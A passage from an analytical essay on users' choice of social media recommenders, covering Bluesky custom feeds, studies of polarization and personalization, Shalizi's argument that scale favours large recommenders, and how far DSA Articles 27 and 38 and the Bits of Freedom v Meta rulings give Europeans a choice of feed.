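But likes are a poor measure of use. Zhou and colleagues used them because Bluesky doesn't reveal who reads or pins a feed. The creator of one feed told them it had served a million people at once during major events, though the most-liked feed in the data had only 50,757 likes. Bluesky also does little to promote custom feeds to newcomers, and one creator had sent thousands of messages explaining them.

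The fact that people keep a default doesn't prove that it serves them well, either. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese TikTok, to turn personalization off for four weeks. Afterwards these users spent less time on the app than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. They also thought worse of Douyin, as one would expect if the unpersonalized feed was duller. The result supports offering the choice, but people had to be paid to make it.

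### Filters with an agenda

Reviglio and Agosti also expect parties, news organizations and ideological groups to offer algorithms to their followers. They fear that skilled people would each claim to have the best algorithm and recreate the old oppression "with a variety of small actors".

In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, an average of only 11 extra hostile posts a day made people colder towards the other party, and most participants noticed no change in their experience of X. A political party could do the same to supporters who installed its filter, and they might be grateful for the filter.

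But *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube, where more partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term effect on attitudes. Hostility may matter more than partisanship, or posts in a person's real feed may matter more than videos in a test. Either way, a party's filter would probably have modest effects.

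A platform's own ranking isn't neutral either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes an experiment that assigned X users to its ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Those who moved to the ranked feed shifted towards more conservative opinions. X's users didn't choose that influence, whereas someone who installs a political party's filter at least knows whose influence they are accepting.

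Reviglio and Agosti's answer to this risk is education and labels for feeds, similar to those on food. Labels would help someone who is suspicious of her filter, but they would do little for a loyal supporter who is pleased to see that 90% of her news comes from the party's paper. I think of this as the same risk we accept when we let adults choose their newspapers, except that a newspaper can't adjust itself to each reader.

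### The advantages of size

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that rival recommenders could compete. *Sub-Re-Intermediation* (Shalizi, 2021) responds to the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who had suggested letting outside companies rank a platform's posts for a commission. Shalizi replies that these companies would still depend on advertising, so they would have the same reasons as Facebook to keep people scrolling. Recommenders that charged their users would have better incentives but would have to compete with free ones.

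His other arguments concern scale. Serving a large share of Facebook's users requires huge spending on computers before the first recommendation goes out, which favours a few big firms. Big firms also have more data. Shalizi assumes, as a rough guide, that the error $e$ in predicting what someone will like falls with the square root of the number of users $n$:

$$e(n) = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \frac{e(2n)}{e(n)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

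Here $k$ is a constant. With the same algorithm, a company with twice as many users therefore makes errors about 29% smaller, and halving the error takes four times as many users.

The formula also implies that the advantage of having more users shrinks as a service grows. Suppose a service with 10,000 users predicts ratings with an error of one point on a five-point scale. With a million users the error would be 0.1 points, and with 100 million it would be 0.01. The first hundredfold increase removes 0.9 points of error and the second only 0.09, which few people would notice. Shalizi draws this conclusion in a footnote. Several very large recommenders could coexist, but one below some minimum size would give worse recommendations to users who switched to it.

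Evidence from Bluesky partly supports Agosti. According to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), a single service, Skyfeed, hosted about 86% of custom feeds. The developer of one widely used tool told Zhou and colleagues that donations no longer covered the server bills. Bluesky's own Discover feed could also learn from data on clicks and views that outsiders didn't get.

On the other hand, most feed creators are hobbyists who earn nothing, so they have no advertising revenue to protect. One of the largest news feeds does carry advertisements, in about 2% of its posts, and made its creator $2,000 to $3,000 in a year. Simple feeds that match keywords cost little to run. Bluesky has begun to share detailed interaction data with outside developers, and in 2026 For You, a personalized feed run by an outsider, became the network's most-liked custom feed. Zhou and colleagues regard its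 success as a return to the centralized, personalized model. The feed's success also suggests that an outsider can compete with the platform's ranking once the platform shares its data, which Facebook and YouTube don't do.

### Other people's data

A recommender that learns from millions of people needs data about them, but the person who installs it can consent to sharing only her own. Giansiracusa's most private setting has the same problem, because it would ignore everything about the user but still rank posts partly by how other users had reacted to them.

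Middleware spreads those records among more organizations. Zhou and colleagues list this among the standard objections, because each new provider is another place where data can leak. On Bluesky, the operator of a custom feed learns which account opened it and when. The re-ranking extensions send a copy of the user's feed, including posts by friends who never joined the experiment, to a remote server.

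A recommender can avoid much of this by doing less. Paper Skygest needs only public posts and the list of accounts a user follows. YouChoose used creators' picks, and a filter on the reader's phone could use the marks she gives each page. None of these would find her a video she didn't know she wanted, which YouTube's recommender does well. Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise in which platforms publish anonymous totals, such as how often people clicked on a post or scrolled past it. These totals would help a creator improve a feed for readers in general, but wouldn't reveal what any one reader likes.

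### Private choices and public harms

The hardest objection for Agosti comes from his own demand for collective control, because if angry posts make a country's politics worse, someone who filters them out still has to live with the votes of people who don't. Giansiracusa admits he doesn't know how user-tuned feeds would affect society.

People's own choices may even be more partisan than a platform's recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, programmed bots to repeat the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then kept copying the user, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots following recommendations watched less partisan content, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. A viewer's partisan history stopped affecting YouTube's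 sidebar recommendations after about 30 videos. These results undermine the assumption that the algorithm drives people to extremes. They don't prove that recommenders people chose for themselves would be more partisan, because choosing a recommender after some thought differs from choosing a video on impulse.

A ranker that is good for society may be less pleasant to use. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding news from reliable and politically varied sources reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but lowered people's ratings of their experience by 0.068. Someone free to choose might well turn such a ranker off. But promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced polarization by almost as much, with no significant drop in those ratings.

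Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently. They have much less reason to do so when only scattered individuals change their ranking. This suggests giving the public a say in the default ranking, which most people keep, and letting each person opt out of it. Agosti doesn't spell out this arrangement, but it would fit both halves of his definition of algorithmic sovereignty.

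Turning off a ranked feed may not undo its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* summarizes the X experiment, in which people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift back in their opinions. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. A right to turn ranking off is therefore most valuable to people who can use it before the ranking has influenced whom they follow.

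## How far does EU law give people a choice of recommender?

When Reviglio and Agosti published their article in 2020, the EU regulated personalization mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. They complained that data protection law governed the data that goes into a personalization algorithm, but no law explicitly addressed the algorithm's output. The woman who follows a Nobel laureate could ask Facebook for the data it held about her, including her clicks on posts about puppies, but she had no right to a feed that ranked the laureate's essay higher.

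The Digital Services Act (DSA) addressed the output two years later. Two of its articles deal specifically with recommenders and give Europeans some choice, though much less than Agosti wanted.

### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 applies to online platforms in general, except those run by small firms. Under the text the Council of the European Union published in September 2022, a platform must explain the "main parameters" of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The platform must also list any options for changing the parameters. If there are several, users must be able to "select and to modify at any time their preferred option", with a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the place where the ranked posts appear.

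This duty to provide a switch applies only where "several options are available". Article 27 doesn't oblige a platform with only one ranking to create another.

Article 38 fills that gap for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. They must offer at least one option "not based on profiling" for each of their recommenders. According to the European Parliament's summary of the final deal, the same duty applies to very large search engines. Bluesky had fewer than 45 million users worldwide at the end of 2025, so it was too small to be covered, but it already let people choose feeds from other providers.

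Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other traits. Article 38 therefore limits the data a ranking may use but lets the company choose the ranking's aim. It doesn't mention chronological order, so a list of what is most popular with all users would qualify, as would a newest-first feed. A feed ordered by scores the reader entered herself might also qualify, since the platform would be following her instructions instead of evaluating her, but no platform has to build one.

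In the earlier example of four posts, Article 27 should let the reader learn that replies count for much more than likes, though perhaps not that they count 27 times as much. On a very large platform, Article 38 could give her the newest-first feed, but neither article gives her the ranking based on her own marks.

| Kind of choice | Example | Does the DSA require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Among the platform's own options | Switching Instagram to a feed without profiling | Yes, on very large platforms |
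| Among other providers' recommenders | Picking a custom feed on Bluesky | No |
| A recommender of one's own | Running a personal formula on one's phone | No |

This puts the DSA near the weak end of Reviglio and Agosti's scale, but it does better on Agosti's four criteria from 2023. Article 27 makes ranking more explainable, and Article 38 makes profiling avoidable. Very large platforms must also assess the risks of their recommenders every year and pay for independent audits, which makes them more accountable. Of the four criteria, "adjustable" depends most on what a company chooses to offer. These resemblances don't show that Agosti influenced the law. Other activists were making similar demands, including Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation that published a manifesto for user control in 2019.

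### The amendment on outside recommenders

Szymielewicz writes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that in 2021 the Panoptykon Foundation fought for an amendment to the DSA that would have forced very large platforms to allow third-party recommenders. The final Articles 27 and 38 contain no such duty, and she acknowledges in part two of the essay that the DSA "does not speak explicitly about third-party content curation services".

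The negotiators extended Article 27's duty to explain ranking from very large platforms to all platforms, according to Panoptykon's *DSA Polish translation needs correction* (2023). More companies therefore had to describe their ranking, but none had to let a competitor replace it.

### Long explanations and few controls

In *Navigating the Digital Services Act* (2024), Reviglio and Matteo Fabbri, a researcher at the IMT School in Lucca, compared what Instagram and TikTok explained about their recommenders with what they let users change. Instagram published detailed "cards" on the signals behind each of its recommenders, while TikTok gave a more general account. On both, users could filter out keywords and choose a feed without personalization, but they couldn't change the parameters the companies described. Reviglio and Fabbri see a risk of "transparency washing", in which companies offer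 explanations instead of control.

In *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, Reviglio and Fabbri attribute this to a "minimalist" reading of Article 27, on which platforms only have to make controls accessible where controls exist. They think the companies have failed to implement the rules on user control. But the minimalist reading fits the wording rather well. If lawmakers had wanted every platform to offer adjustable parameters, they could have left out the condition that several options be available.

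The condition matters less on very large platforms because Article 38 requires them to offer a second option. Article 27 then governs how easily people can reach that option and keep it. A Dutch court combined the two articles this way in 2025.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Meta offered feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), the Dutch digital-rights organization that took Meta to court, the company hid this option behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone closed them or moved to another section.

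In April 2025 Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about Meta to the Irish regulator, because Meta's EU subsidiary is in Dublin. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for a fast, provisional ruling before the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*).

The court ruled against Meta on 2 October, and *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out its reasoning. A user has to act deliberately to select a feed without profiling, so moving to another section of the app can't count as a decision to give that feed up. If she has to choose again each time, she doesn't have a "preferred option" in the sense of Article 27. The repetition also causes "choice fatigue", which the court found contrary to Article 25, the DSA's ban on manipulative design. The judge called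 users' freedom to choose a recommender "fundamental to the exercise of freedom of information gathering", which is close to Agosti's view of why ranking matters.

The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when she moves between sections or closes the app. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's Android home page and in the short-video sections of both services. If it didn't comply within two weeks, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The order covered only users in the Netherlands.

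Meta argued that the urgency would end with the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri considers the two arguments inconsistent and concludes that the company never intended to comply. That goes too far, because a defendant can reasonably say both that an order should be short and that the work would be slow. The later timetable is better evidence against Meta. Meta asked for a delay until 31 January 2026, as Bits of Freedom reported, and got one until 31 December 2025. It introduced the changes on 6 January, a little over three months after the ruling, but about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

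On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judges ruled mainly on urgency and penalties, because Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA. This limits the judgment's value as a precedent. Meta still disagrees with the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings.

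They also rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small downward arrow leading to Instagram's other feed was too obscure. They did not rule on its complaint about the features users lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had attached no claim to it. A platform might therefore make the alternative permanent and easy to find but still unpleasant to use.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can check how the lower courts applied the law but won't reassess the facts. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published in August, reports that Meta now seems to comply with all the orders, though the two sides are still discussing whether it did so in time. The organization had spent months checking compliance. Meta often shows different versions of a screen to different groups of users, so when a tester couldn't find the switch,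 it might have been because of an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. Agosti's volunteers had faced the same problem with Facebook's feed, which they could observe only one account at a time.

Meta also argued that the matter belongs to the European Commission and EU-level regulators and is "not for courts in individual countries". Fabbri replies that private lawsuits are one of the ways to enforce the DSA. He is right about the law, but Meta has a practical point, since a court has secured a right for Instagram users in Rotterdam that no court has secured for users in Antwerp. The Commission could remove the difference by explaining what Article 27 requires of a switch, but it had not done so by July 2026.

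The Commission has put more effort into the risks of recommenders than into choice among them. In July 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the dangers of its "addictive design", including highly personalized recommendations. If the finding stands, Meta may have to change its default feed. This would help people who never open the settings, but it wouldn't give anyone another recommender.

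### How many people use the other feed?

Nobody outside the platforms seems to know how many people choose the feeds Article 38 requires. Szymielewicz writes that few do, and that many who try them switch back, but she gives no figures. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to a recommender without profiling, so it probably didn't have good numbers then.

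Low use of the alternative feeds would be hard to interpret in any case. Szymielewicz says they are usually chronological or based on what is trending, and so either irrelevant or poor in quality. She quotes a warning from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, that unattractive alternatives let platforms claim that users prefer ranking for engagement. Reviglio and Fabbri also doubt the value of a feed with no personalization, and Agosti never asked for one. He wanted readers to control how a feed adapts to them, whereas Article 38 lets them refuse the adaptation.

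Meta could use its own records to estimate how much the obstacles mattered, by comparing Dutch and Belgian users. Since January 2026 most Dutch users have been able to keep the unprofiled feed, but the Dutch order gave Belgians no such right. If use of that feed rose sharply in the Netherlands and stayed flat in Belgium, the earlier neglect was probably due in large part to Meta's design.

### Better controls or other people's recommenders

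Reviglio and Fabbri would start with controls that platforms could add to their existing systems. A user could set the percentage of her feed that is personalized, or keep several separately personalized feeds in one account. She could also edit the interests the platform has inferred about her. Douyin already allows this in China, where the law requires platforms to let people select or remove these interest tags. Its users can open a category such as "food delicacies", pick "traditional snacks" and decide how much weight it gets. Panoptykon's 2023 prototype lets users choose which data the recommender may learn from.

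These controls would make ranking more adjustable, but the platform would still own the recommender and decide how it responds. Reviglio and Fabbri also list some costs:

- People may ignore elaborate controls or tire of them.
- More disclosure could help those who want to game the ranking.
- Filtering by relevance could narrow what a person sees.
- Companies may lose engagement, and with it income.

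They accept the limits of their approach because they fear that platforms would resist more ambitious demands so strongly that nothing would change.

Szymielewicz expects the opposite problem, that platforms will evade each new duty and fight it in court. The Dutch case supports her to some extent, since more than ten months passed after the first ruling before Bits of Freedom could say that Meta seemed to be complying with an order about a switch. She would rather let independent companies supply the ranking. She cites Laurens Naudts and colleagues, who propose a "right to constructive optimization" that would give people meaningful alternatives in how a recommender works, including a choice of who operates it.

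To achieve this, Szymielewicz proposes changing three laws. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful platforms, already requires some messaging services to work with their rivals. She would extend that duty to social networks and let users replace the platform's ranking with one from an independent service. A user could then keep her Facebook account and friends while another company ranked their posts.

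The planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that Szymielewicz expected the Commission to propose in the last quarter of 2026, could give people a right to connect to a platform with their own software. Of all these proposals, this one is closest to the filter that Reviglio and Agosti designed for the reader's phone, and it would let people use a recommender of their own. Szymielewicz also hopes the law will close a loophole in the DSA's ban on manipulative design, which exempts practices already covered by consumer or data protection law.

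Her third proposal is that the Commission read Article 27 as favouring a choice of outside recommenders. This seems the weakest of the three, because the article concerns options the platform itself offers. A revision of the DSA, which she says is planned for 2027, would be a more reliable way to secure that choice.

Szymielewicz's plan would give independent providers access to the platforms' records of who is connected to whom, but her essay doesn't explain how to protect people who never chose those providers. She also writes that ranking for engagement "simply has to go". Like Agosti, she wants both more individual choice and a collective decision, which in her case would take engagement ranking away even from people who like it.

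### A reason for platforms to give up control

Platforms may soon have a legal incentive to let users choose their recommender. EU law generally protects hosting companies from liability for what their users post. In 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a service can lose this protection if it uses an algorithm to control how content spreads (Hof, 2026, *The Algorithm, Singular*). The cases concerned pornographic websites and an app that warns drivers about police checks, but the principle could also apply to social networks.

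A German court has since named Bluesky and the fediverse network Mastodon as examples of services that could keep their protection. Hof (2026) says in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* that the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds, but finds its reasoning about user control promising. If other courts follow it, a platform that does all the ranking itself could face more lawsuits over what its users post than one that lets them choose how posts are ranked.
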